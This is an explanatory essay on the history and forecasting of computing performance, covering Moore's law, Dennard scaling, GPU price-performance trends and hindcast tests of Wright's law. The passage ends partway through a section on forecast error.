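# Will exponential growth in computing last for decades, and how much of it depends on business choices?

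## Which trends are meant, and what would make one inevitable

Computers have become faster and cheaper at a roughly steady percentage rate for most of a century. The best-known version of this trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel. Economists, engineers and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) routinely extend such trends by ten to thirty years. Some of them treat the growth as close to a fact of nature, while others think it has lasted only because firms and governments kept paying for it. Who is right depends a good deal on which trend is meant, because "computing power" covers several quantities that don't all grow at the same rate.

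A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage each year. Its growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies by a fixed factor. With a doubling time of two years, or about 41% growth a year, the quantity doubles 15 times in 30 years and grows by a factor of about 33,000 (2¹⁵). Lengthening the doubling time to three years reduces this to 10 doublings and a factor of 1,024, so the quantity ends up 1/32 as large.

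### What "computing power" can mean

Engineers count the components on a chip, mostly transistors, the microscopic switches that do the computing. They also measure density, the number of components in a given area, which can grow at a different rate. *CPU DB*, a 2012 study of 790 processors by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, found that in the 25 years after Intel's 80386 the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold while the number on a chip rose 16,000-fold. The number rose more because makers also built larger chips and packed the parts closer together.

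Cost per transistor is a separate trend. Chris Mack, a specialist in lithography (the printing of patterns onto silicon), wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015) that it had fallen from $30 to about a billionth of a dollar in fifty years. Over the last of those decades, the cost of making a square centimetre of chip rose about 10% a year while the area of a transistor fell about 25% a year, so each transistor got roughly 17% cheaper every year. If the cost per square centimetre ever rises faster than transistors shrink, transistors will get more expensive even as density keeps growing. Mack thought this might happen as early as 2015.

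Buyers care more about what the chip does. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs through each second, in gigahertz (GHz, billions per second). Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that the price-performance of AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Operations per joule measure the work a chip does with a given amount of electricity, and for leading machine-learning chips they rise 40% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). Total computing installed covers all the machines in place, so it depends on how many chips people buy as well as how good the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that the total for AI tripled in 2025, growing much faster than the chips improved.

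Two Intel desktop processors show how far these measures can diverge. Semiconductor Engineering (2014) compared the Pentium 4 570J of November 2004 with the Core i7 4790K of June 2014. In almost ten years, clock speed rose 5%, from 3.8 GHz to 4.0 GHz, while the transistor count rose elevenfold, from about 125 million to about 1.4 billion. Rated power fell from 115 watts to 88. In 2002, people in the industry had predicted 30 GHz processors by 2010.

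### What Moore claimed

Moore's original claim was narrower than most later versions. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) concerned the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past some point defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965, observed that it had been doubling about every year, and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

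Moore drew the line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* timeline entry. (Ten doublings multiply by 1,024, so the arithmetic works if the starting point is 64 components rather than 50. Fairchild was about to release a chip of roughly that size.) The claim was partly economic from the start, because the doubling applied to the number of components it paid to put on a chip, which may be well below the number that was technically possible. Moore also thought manufacturers could raise yields, the share of chips that work, as far as was "economically justified" through engineering effort, without new science.

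Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) estimated that complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959 and divided that growth among its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, for a combined factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning better circuit and device designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. The newest memory chips wasted almost none, so Moore expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. Chip size and line width alone had supplied about 9.3 of the 16 doublings, or roughly one every 21 months. Moore now forecast that complexity would double every two years by the end of the decade. The 18-month figure in many later versions of the law appears in neither paper, though memory chips did double at about that rate, according to Mack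 in IEEE Spectrum.

The two-year rate has lasted for decades. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that Rubin, an AI chip announced in January 2026, has 336 billion. That makes 27 doublings in 54 years. Rubin is two pieces of silicon in one package, but counting only one of them removes only one doubling.

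### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

For about thirty years, Dennard scaling kept chips from overheating as engineers packed more transistors onto them. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltages by some factor κ. The current also falls by a factor of κ, so power, which is voltage times current, falls by a factor of κ². The area shrinks by the same factor of κ², so heat per unit of area stays the same. The transistor also switches κ times faster. The team built devices with κ = 5 and found that they behaved much as predicted.

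Leakage limited how far voltages could be cut. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, but some current leaks through below the threshold. How sharply this leakage falls as the gate voltage drops depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor doesn't make it fall faster. Dennard and colleagues pointed this out in the original paper, but it mattered little while thresholds were high. In a hot chip, each cut of about 0.1 volts in the threshold multiplies leakage roughly tenfold. By the mid-2000s, with supply voltages at 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, concluded that cutting voltages further would raise total power for the same performance. They also calculated the effects of shrinking transistors while keeping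 the voltage constant. The table compares shrinking with and without a voltage cut for κ = 1.4, which halves the area of a transistor, and assumes that designers use the extra speed.

| Effect of one shrink (κ = 1.4) | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | κ²: doubles | κ²: doubles |
| Speed | κ: up 40% | κ: up 40% |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ²: halves | no change |
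| Energy per operation | 1/κ³: down to about a third | 1/κ: down to about 70% |
| Heat per unit area | no change | κ²: doubles |

Clock speeds stopped climbing because a chip's heat cannot keep doubling every two years, but design choices also contributed. Designers had split the work into more and shorter steps, from two in the 80386 to more than 30 in a late Pentium 4, which raised clock speeds much faster than transistors improved. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that processors of 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz if clock speeds had merely kept up with the transistors. Those design choices were also the main reason power density rose about 30-fold before the stall, according to Horowitz, Alon and colleagues in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005). When heat became the binding limit, designers went back to longer steps, and clock speeds stalled although transistors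 kept getting faster. Today's top desktop chips run only 50% faster than the Pentium of 2004. AMD's have peaked at 5.7 GHz since 2022, as TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reported in December 2026, and TweakTown's *Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus CPU Review* (2026) lists the same peak for Intel's Core Ultra 9 285K.

As a result, the speed of a single program grew more slowly after about 2004, having risen by more than 50% a year until then, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Makers used their growing number of transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that throughput, the number of tasks a machine finishes in a given time, kept improving at its old rate until about 2015, a decade after the speed of a single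 task had fallen behind. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) therefore seems right about the decades before 2005 but too strong as a general rule, because transistor counts have kept rising without Dennard scaling, though each added transistor now brings less benefit.

### S-curves, and chains of them

Clock speed followed something like an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, a quantity y with a ceiling K grows at the rate r(1 − y/K), where r is the rate at the start. At a tenth of the ceiling, it still grows at 90% of r, and slightly noisy data would look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even though only about three doublings remain. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling lies ahead.

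A long exponential can still emerge from a series of short S-curves if new technologies take over as old ones flatten. Suppose a new technology matures every ten years, each with a ceiling 32 times higher than the last. That is five doublings per decade, so a line along the tops of the curves doubles every two years as long as successors keep arriving. That pace depends on how much each technology raises the ceiling and the time between one technology and the next, rather than on any single curve.

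The gaps between successive technologies can depend on when somebody needs the next one. CMOS, the low-power circuit design in nearly all modern chips, dates from 1963. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the makers of complex chips stayed with an older design, nMOS, until the 1980s, when their largest chips passed 10 watts. Heat then made CMOS worth adopting, because a CMOS processor needed about a tenth of the power. But when Moore's "cleverness" ran out, nothing replaced it, and the doubling time went from one year to two. For the period after miniaturisation, *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* argues that software, algorithms and new hardware designs will bring large gains, but that these will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Such gains would form an irregular chain of S-curves, and their sum need not look exponential.

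### Direction, pace and end point

Someone who calls the growth of computing inevitable might mean that computing was bound to grow, that it was bound to grow at the rate it did, or that it will keep growing until it reaches a limit nobody can change. These are separate claims, and evidence about one may be nearly useless for judging another.

The trend's direction, toward smaller transistors, is the easiest part to defend as inevitable. While Dennard scaling held, smaller transistors were cheaper and faster and used less power, so any firm able to make them had reason to. An industry managed quite differently would probably have shrunk transistors too, though perhaps later.

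The pace of progress looks more open to choice. Danowitz and colleagues found that new generations of chip technology arrived every two to three years up to the 130-nanometre generation and about every two years after that, with Intel apparently driving the schedule. Silicon had not become easier to work with. Choices affect total computing power even more directly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, in the rush after ChatGPT's release, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

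Physics mostly determines where a trend ends, but cost can matter too. Chip voltages stopped falling because of leakage current, which depends on temperature. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues considered running chips cold so that voltages could keep falling. Hardly anyone thought refrigeration was worth the money, which is partly why voltages stopped near one volt.

A technologically fixed trend would continue at about the same pace under any plausible business strategy or policy. A choice-dependent trend is one whose pace or survival changes when firms, investors or governments decide differently. Most real trends fall somewhere between these extremes. One way to place a trend is to ask how its doubling time would change if everyone spent half as much on it. If a doubling time of two years lengthened only to 25 months, the trend would be close to fixed, and 30 years would still bring growth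 by a factor of more than 20,000. If it lengthened to four years, the factor would be about 180.

Nobody can run that experiment, so people still disagree. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued that the trend was inevitable. Mack, in IEEE Spectrum, argued that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable, and credited hard work, ingenuity, market incentives and a prophecy that companies fulfilled because they feared falling behind. Mack's account of the causes is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the trend was inevitable. If competition would have driven any set of chip makers to the same effort, the trend was close to inevitable despite the enormous work it took. The answer depends on whether the effort could plausibly have been much smaller or larger.

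Loose definitions make that harder to judge. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* describes the law as a fluid idea that changes form and so cannot end. A trend that people redefine whenever it stalls will look inevitable whatever happens, though the description may be fair as history. Prices are also hard to interpret, because they change with profit margins as well as with technology. *The Price of Progress* (2025) addresses this for the cost of running AI models by fitting a separate trend to open-weight models, which anyone may download and offer as a service. Sellers of these models face more competition, so a fall in price is more likely to reflect a technical gain. Dividing out the fall in hardware prices then leaves an estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning improved methods that give the same result with fewer operations. The estimate is imperfect because margins on open models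 can also shrink.

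## The measured record of computing performance since the nineteenth century

The longest measured series of computing performance starts in 1850, with clerks adding figures by hand. The economist Nordhaus (2007) compiled it in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* from the prices and speeds of 253 devices, ranging from abacuses and geared calculators to personal computers. Later researchers have extended the record to current general-purpose processors and the chips that run AI. All of these studies find fast growth since the 1940s, but their growth rates for the same years can differ several-fold, mostly because they measure different things.

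### One scale for clerks and microprocessors

These devices have few tasks in common, and many early calculators could not multiply. Nordhaus set the speed of hand calculation at one unit and rated each device against it. One unit is roughly the speed of someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. For machines from before about 1944, the rating depends mainly on how fast they added. If a machine couldn't multiply, Nordhaus assumed that its operator multiplied by repeated addition.

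Electronic computers needed broader measures. One of them, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, defines computing power as the information a machine delivers per second:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The first bracket is the information each operation handles, which rises with the machine's memory and its word length, the number of binary digits it processes at once. The second is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For modern machines, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are standard sets of timed programs, and linked the different benchmarks through reference machines. One common reference machine, the VAX 11/780, is about 150 million times as fast as a person by this measure.

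Small errors at each link in the chained index could add up over a gain of trillions of times, so Nordhaus checked the index from end to end. A colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell PC. With those times, Moravec's formula gives a speed 470 billion times a person's, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. The 15% gap is small relative to the total gain, though the test covered only arithmetic.

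Nordhaus calculated the cost per computation by spreading each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding running costs. Between 1850 and 2006, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold and the cost of a computation in constant dollars fell about 7 trillion-fold. The cost fell further when measured in hours of work at the going wage, by 73 trillion-fold, because wages rose faster than prices. Nordhaus estimates the overall improvement at 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion-fold, depending on the measure.

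### The break around 1945

Computing per dollar grew by an average of about 21% a year over 156 years, but that average doesn't describe the century before 1945 or most of the decades since. Nordhaus fitted a line whose slope could change in 1945 and every ten years after that. The table shows the results as ordinary annual percentages, converted from Nordhaus's logarithmic rates.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
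|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The slope before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other calculations in the paper suggest gains of about 3% a year, close to the gains in the economy as a whole. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. A break in 1944 fits the data best, although neighbouring years fit almost as well.

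Makers produced about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, yet the typical machine of 1900–1939 was less than three times as fast as its late-nineteenth-century predecessor. Performance began to grow rapidly only when relays and vacuum tubes replaced gears and levers. This counts against the idea that a growing market is enough to produce an exponential trend, whatever the technology.

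The early data are poor. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered it reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Even the ranking of devices could depend on the operator. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best local electric-calculator operator in four of five events. But these errors are far too small to explain the break, because machines of the 1950s were thousands of times as fast as those of 1900–1939.

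Growth after 1945 was also uneven. It slowed in the 1970s, for reasons Nordhaus could not establish, and sped up sharply in the mid-1980s. Someone in 1985 who extended the previous decade's trend to 2005 would have expected about a 75-fold gain in computing per dollar, but Nordhaus's fitted rates imply that the gain was more than 700,000-fold.

The best-known chart of the same history, by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, is much smoother. It plots calculations per second per $1,000 for several dozen machines since 1900, from electromechanical tabulators to integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, they follow a curve that bends gently upward. Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* put the doubling time at three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966, and about one year by the time of writing.

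The two accounts conflict over the decades before the Second World War. Kurzweil's doubling every three years implies about 1,000-fold growth from 1910 to 1940, while Nordhaus found perhaps tenfold growth over a longer period. Part of the gap arises because Kurzweil's first period runs to 1950, so it averages years of slow growth with the start of rapid growth. The choice of machines may explain some of the rest, since a curve through landmark machines can rise earlier than one that includes ordinary office calculators.

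Nordhaus's break contradicts the claim that growth has been smooth since 1900, but not the claim that growth after 1945 continued through the moves from tubes to transistors to microprocessors. The fastest decade in Nordhaus's table, 1985 to 1995, came well inside the microprocessor era, so growth can also speed up without a change of technology. The shape of the early curve matters because a gradual bend suggests a process that was already under way, while a kink suggests that something particular happened in the 1940s.

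### General-purpose processors since 2000

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's series with benchmarks from SPEC, a consortium of computer makers. SPEC replaces its test programs every few years, so they linked the versions through computers that had run both. One Cisco server, for example, scored 83 on a 2006 test and 9.86 on its 2017 successor, which gives the conversion factor. They then matched the scores to the chips' release prices and allowed the trend's slope to change in 2005 and 2015.

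The next table gives their results for integer programs, which work with whole numbers and do tasks such as compiling code and compressing files. It again uses ordinary percentages, whereas Coyle and Hampton report changes in base-10 logarithms. A "25.4%" decline in their tables means that cost fell about 44% a year.

| Change per year, integer programs | Before 2005 | 2005–2015 | After 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
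| Speed of a single task | +33% | +17% | +9% |
| Throughput | +32% | +42% | +20% |
| Cost of single-task speed | −22% | −13% | −5% |
| Cost of throughput | −44% | −22% | −11% |

Throughput grew faster than single-task speed as chipmakers put more cores on each chip. The speed test times one copy of a program, while the throughput test runs many copies at once. A chip with 16 cores can finish up to 16 times as many copies in the same time as a chip with one such core, though the real gain is smaller because the cores share memory. Each copy still takes as long as it would on the single-core chip. A company serving thousands of web customers benefits from nearly all of the added throughput, but someone waiting for one long calculation that can't be split gets almost no benefit.

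Throughput also grew faster after 2005 than before, but the cost per unit of throughput fell only half as fast. Dividing the growth in performance by the growth in performance per dollar suggests that chip prices fell about a quarter each year before 2005 and rose about 10% a year in the following decade. This estimate is rough, because Coyle and Hampton had prices for only a few hundred of the thousands of systems with benchmark scores. But it means that some of the slowdown in performance per dollar came from chip prices rather than chip performance.

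Averaged over integer and floating-point programs (the latter work with decimals, as in scientific models), the cost of computing fell 36% a year before 2005, 19% a year in the next decade and only 3% a year from 2015 to 2022. The last figure is low largely because one of the four benchmarks, the cost of single-task speed in floating-point work, rose about 15% a year. Coyle and Hampton think this may partly reflect demand from AI and similar uses.

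The result also depends on the dates chosen for the bends. When they moved the bends to 2006, 2013 and 2017, they found that the average cost stopped falling between 2013 and 2017 and then fell about 14% a year. In this version, the slowdown looks like a pause followed by a partial recovery, whereas in the other it looks like a lasting change after 2015.

A new database points to a slowdown in transistor counts too. Koomey first presented it publicly in October 2026, in *What's next for computing?* (2026), and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The evidence is a chart of transistors per chip for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, from 1975 to 2025, which compares each year's average with a fitted line and with a doubling every two years. MIT released the database, which also covers graphics chips, on 17 November 2026 (Koomey,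 *MIT processor database just released*, 2026).

A straight line fitted to fifty years of data has one slope, so it cannot show a slowdown by itself. The evidence for a slowdown is that recent yearly averages have fallen behind the line, and those averages describe the average CPU. Record chips can keep the old pace even as the typical processor slows. Nvidia's Rubin, one of the largest AI chips on the market, is still on the two-year line.

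### Chips for AI

Most AI now runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple operations in parallel. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted exponential trends to 102 chips that Nvidia released for data centres from 2007 to 2025. Peak speed with 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, and with the more precise 32-bit numbers every 1.67 years. Memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data move between memory and processor) grew much more slowly, doubling about every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

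The speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which much scientific computing needs, doubled every 2 to 3.8 years, depending on the type of chip. On Nvidia's best chips, it has fallen since peaking in 2022. By 2025, AMD's top chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's decline came from a design choice rather than a physical limit on 64-bit speed. Circuits for 64-bit and 16-bit arithmetic have to share the space on a chip, and Nvidia gave more of it to the 16-bit circuits that AI uses.

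For every quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant dollars. This measures what buyers got for their money rather than what each new chip model offered. Performance per dollar grew by an estimated 49% a year, but the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 66%, because there are only 12 quarters of data.

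The growth was also uneven. Until mid-2024, most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and its close relatives, and price-performance rose only about 6% a year. Price-performance then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. Within this single product cycle, the estimated trend would have ranged from stagnation to a boom, depending on whether it was fitted to the first six quarters or the last six.

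The rate looks similar over a longer period. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, and it delivers about 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar in nine years, or about 49% a year.

An older estimate, which would have been available to many AI forecasters, showed slower growth. In 2022 Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs common in machine-learning research, the doubling time was 2.07 years. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had begun buying better GPUs. It preferred about 2.5 years as a measure of improvement in the hardware itself. Earlier estimates by other groups ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

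### How the measure changes the verdict

The rates below are all for GPUs and other AI chips. The last column, which is not a forecast, extends each rate for ten years to show how much the choice of measure matters.

| What is measured | Source | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at whatever precision is fastest ("Huang's law") | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 138% | 0.8 years | about 5,800-fold |
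| Peak 16-bit speed | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 62% | 1.4 years | 127-fold |
| Performance per dollar, average purchase, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |
| Peak 16-bit speed per dollar of release price | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 41% | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| Peak 32-bit speed per dollar, 2006–2021 | Epoch AI | 33% | 2.5 years | 17-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 23% | 3.4 years | 8-fold |
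| Memory bandwidth per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues | 8% | 9.2 years | 2-fold |

Number precision explains much of the top row. A 2024 version of Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is based on a claimed 1,000-fold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second in 2016 to 20,000 trillion in 2024. The first figure is for 16-bit numbers. The second is for 4-bit numbers and includes a further doubling that applies only when at least half the values in the data are zeros. Halving the width of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for two doublings, and the zeros account for one more. That leaves about seven of the ten doublings, or one every 14 months, which is still very fast. But designers can't repeat the step from 16 bits to 4 many more times.

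Low precision is a real gain for AI models that tolerate it, so excluding low-precision performance altogether would also mislead. Epoch AI's recent series compromises by multiplying operations per second by the bit width of the numbers. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the bit width shows no improvement on this measure.

Peak speed is how fast a chip could calculate if data always arrived in time. In the Nvidia data, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth doubled about every 2.5 years, so a program has to do more and more calculations on each piece of data to keep the processor busy. A program limited by memory bandwidth speeds up only as fast as the bandwidth grows. After ten years at these rates, it would run 8 times as fast, while the chip's advertised speed would have risen 127-fold. Even a program that never waits for data may fall short of the advertised speed, because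 Nvidia calculates that figure at a clock speed the chip can hold only briefly.

Prices are harder to establish than speeds. Nvidia seldom publishes a price for its best data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the chips from their per-dollar trends. They also did not adjust prices for inflation, which makes their per-dollar growth look somewhat slower than Epoch AI's.

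Epoch AI estimates what buyers actually paid, but its figures are not directly comparable across chip designers. Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The gap would probably be smaller for an outside customer, because Google's price would also include a profit.

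The older record has similar problems. From 1969 to 2004 the official US price index for computers fell by roughly 20% a year relative to other prices, while the cost of computing in Nordhaus's series fell by about 40% a year. One reason is that official statisticians priced a computer's components, whereas Nordhaus priced the tasks it performed. The task-based figure is also flawed, because computers came to include much that doesn't compute. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor.

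Finally, the best chip and the average purchase can follow different trends. Nvidia's top chip of each year gained speed faster than its data-centre range as a whole, but its price also rose faster, by 23% a year against 15%. As a result, performance per dollar grew two to three percentage points more slowly at the top. Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into one index, but the result depends on how much computing each did, and they had no data on that. The cost of computing fell about 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs did 5% of it by 2022, and about 17% a year if they did half.

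The right measure depends on the question. A forecast of how much AI training a given budget will buy should use performance per dollar at the prices buyers pay, with some allowance for memory. A claim about the limits of the technology should use the best chip at a fixed precision. Forecasters go wrong when they use a rate from the top of the table for a question that calls for one near the bottom.

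### What a fitted line cannot reveal

Nordhaus's regression dates the break in the trend but doesn't explain it. The break came when electronic parts were replacing mechanical ones, but also during a war in which governments badly wanted fast calculation and would pay for it. In peacetime, the switch to electronics might have happened just as quickly, or it might have taken another twenty years. Because there was only one such transition, no statistical test on this series can separate the two causes.

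More recent trends reflect both technical progress and customers' willingness to pay more. The release prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose about 15% a year and their power ratings about 5%. Measured in doublings, 16-bit speed per dollar grew nearly 30% less than 16-bit speed per chip. Speed per chip therefore rose partly because customers accepted more expensive, hotter chips. If they had refused, Nvidia would presumably have designed smaller chips, and speed per chip would have risen more slowly even with the same factories and physics.

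Competition and policy also affect computing performance per dollar. Coyle and Hampton found that the price of renting computers over the internet in Britain fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market. This pattern appears even in prices that aren't adjusted for better hardware. In the AI series, Nvidia's H20 gives less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar, because Nvidia built it mainly to satisfy American export rules. The H20 accounted for about a tenth of spending in early 2025. Without it, the average performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data for that quarter would have been about 9% higher.

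These effects are small beside a trillion-fold gain. They show that choices can change the trend, but not how much it would change if the whole industry chose differently. The datasets include only machines that somebody paid to develop and build, and none records what chip makers spent on research and factories to get from one generation to the next. The charts would therefore look the same whether growth stayed steady as that spending rose and fell, which would suggest that technology set the pace, or stayed steady only because spending kept climbing.

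## How well past trends predict later ones: statistical tests

Computing improved quickly for decades, but that record does not show whether anyone could have relied on the trend in advance. Researchers test this with hindcasts, in which they apply a forecasting rule to data only up to some past year and compare its forecasts with what happened afterward. A single technology's history is too short for many such trials, so the main studies pool dozens of technologies, most of them unrelated to computing. In these studies, simple extrapolation did fairly well at ten years and worse at twenty, and the errors grew regularly enough for researchers to predict their typical size. There is very little data for testing forecasts at thirty years, the horizon of many claims about computing.

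### Hindcasting 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, memory chips, solar panels, aluminium and beer. For each technology, it used 10 to 39 years of annual figures for production and inflation-adjusted unit cost.

Wright's law is the best known of the rules, apart from the generalised Moore's law. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft. Under this law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (everything produced so far) doubles.

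| Rule | What cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's law with a one-year lag | Cumulative production up to the year before | Close to Wright's law |
| Generalised Moore's law | The date | Almost as good, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard's rule | This year's production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's rule | This year's production and cumulative production | Worse at long horizons |
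| Nordhaus's rule | The date and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

Suppose a hindcast for memory chips starts in 1985. The researchers fit the rule to the costs before 1985 and extend the fitted line to each later year with a known cost. They measure each error on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts the same as a forecast of half the true cost. Then they move the starting year to 1986 and repeat. Nagy and colleagues did this for every technology and every possible starting year. They dropped Nordhaus's rule because its errors were so large and erratic, which left 37,745 errors to analyse.

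The errors grew similarly under all five remaining rules. The paper's fitted values imply a typical error of about 7% at the start, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and nearly a factor of 3 after twenty. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

The hindcasts also favoured Wright's law, which predicts cost from production, because they used the production that later took place. A real forecaster would have to predict production first, which adds another source of error. The generalised Moore's law uses only the date, and it was still nearly as accurate.

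### Why the two best rules nearly tie

Sahal had explained in 1979 why these two rules might be hard to tell apart. Suppose that cost falls exponentially at rate a, while cumulative production x grows exponentially at rate g:

cost = B·e^(−at)

x = A·e^(gt)

The second equation gives the time at which production reaches any level: t = ln(x/A) ÷ g. Putting this into the first equation removes time altogether:

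cost = B·(x/A)^(−a/g)

This is Wright's law, with an exponent of a/g. When production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same curve, so data on cost and production can't distinguish between them.

Production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case that Nagy and colleagues examined. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives figures for one example, transistors. The logarithm of their cost fell by 0.498 a year and the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.582, so Sahal's formula gives an exponent of 0.86, close to the 0.85 found by estimating Wright's law directly.

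Several causal explanations fit such data equally well. Firms may learn by producing, which lowers costs. Costs may fall for reasons unrelated to production, such as research elsewhere. Or falling prices may attract buyers and so raise production. An apparent effect of cumulative production can also be due to other factors. For example, *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects* attributes much of the cost decline in several power technologies to economies of scale rather than to learning.

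The generalised Moore's law and Wright's law fit the historical series about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly if the growth of production changes. At the historical rate, the cost of a transistor falls about 145-fold in ten years. If the growth rate of cumulative production halved, the generalised Moore's law would still give a 145-fold fall, because under that law cost depends only on the date. Wright's law would give a fall of only about 12-fold, so under it the trend depends heavily on how much firms choose to produce.

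Booms and slumps in production do little to help distinguish the laws, because cumulative production smooths them out. Suppose production grows by about 10% a year and typically varies by 10 percentage points around that rate. Under an approximation that Lafond and colleagues derived, the growth of cumulative production then varies by only about 2 points. On a logarithmic chart, cumulative production therefore looks much like a straight line through time.

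To break the tie, researchers would need data on technologies whose production stopped growing exponentially or suddenly began growing much faster. Nagy and colleagues had too few of these. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Magee and others on technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. That favours the generalised Moore's law if patents are a fair measure of experience. Weapons production in the Second World War offers another test, because governments raised output for reasons unrelated to cost.

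Nor does a successful hindcast show that a trend was inevitable, since costs could fall predictably just because chip makers reliably reinvested their profits.

### A formula for the forecast error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out to predict how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

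this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The shocks make some years better than others, and their standard deviation, s, is the technology's volatility.

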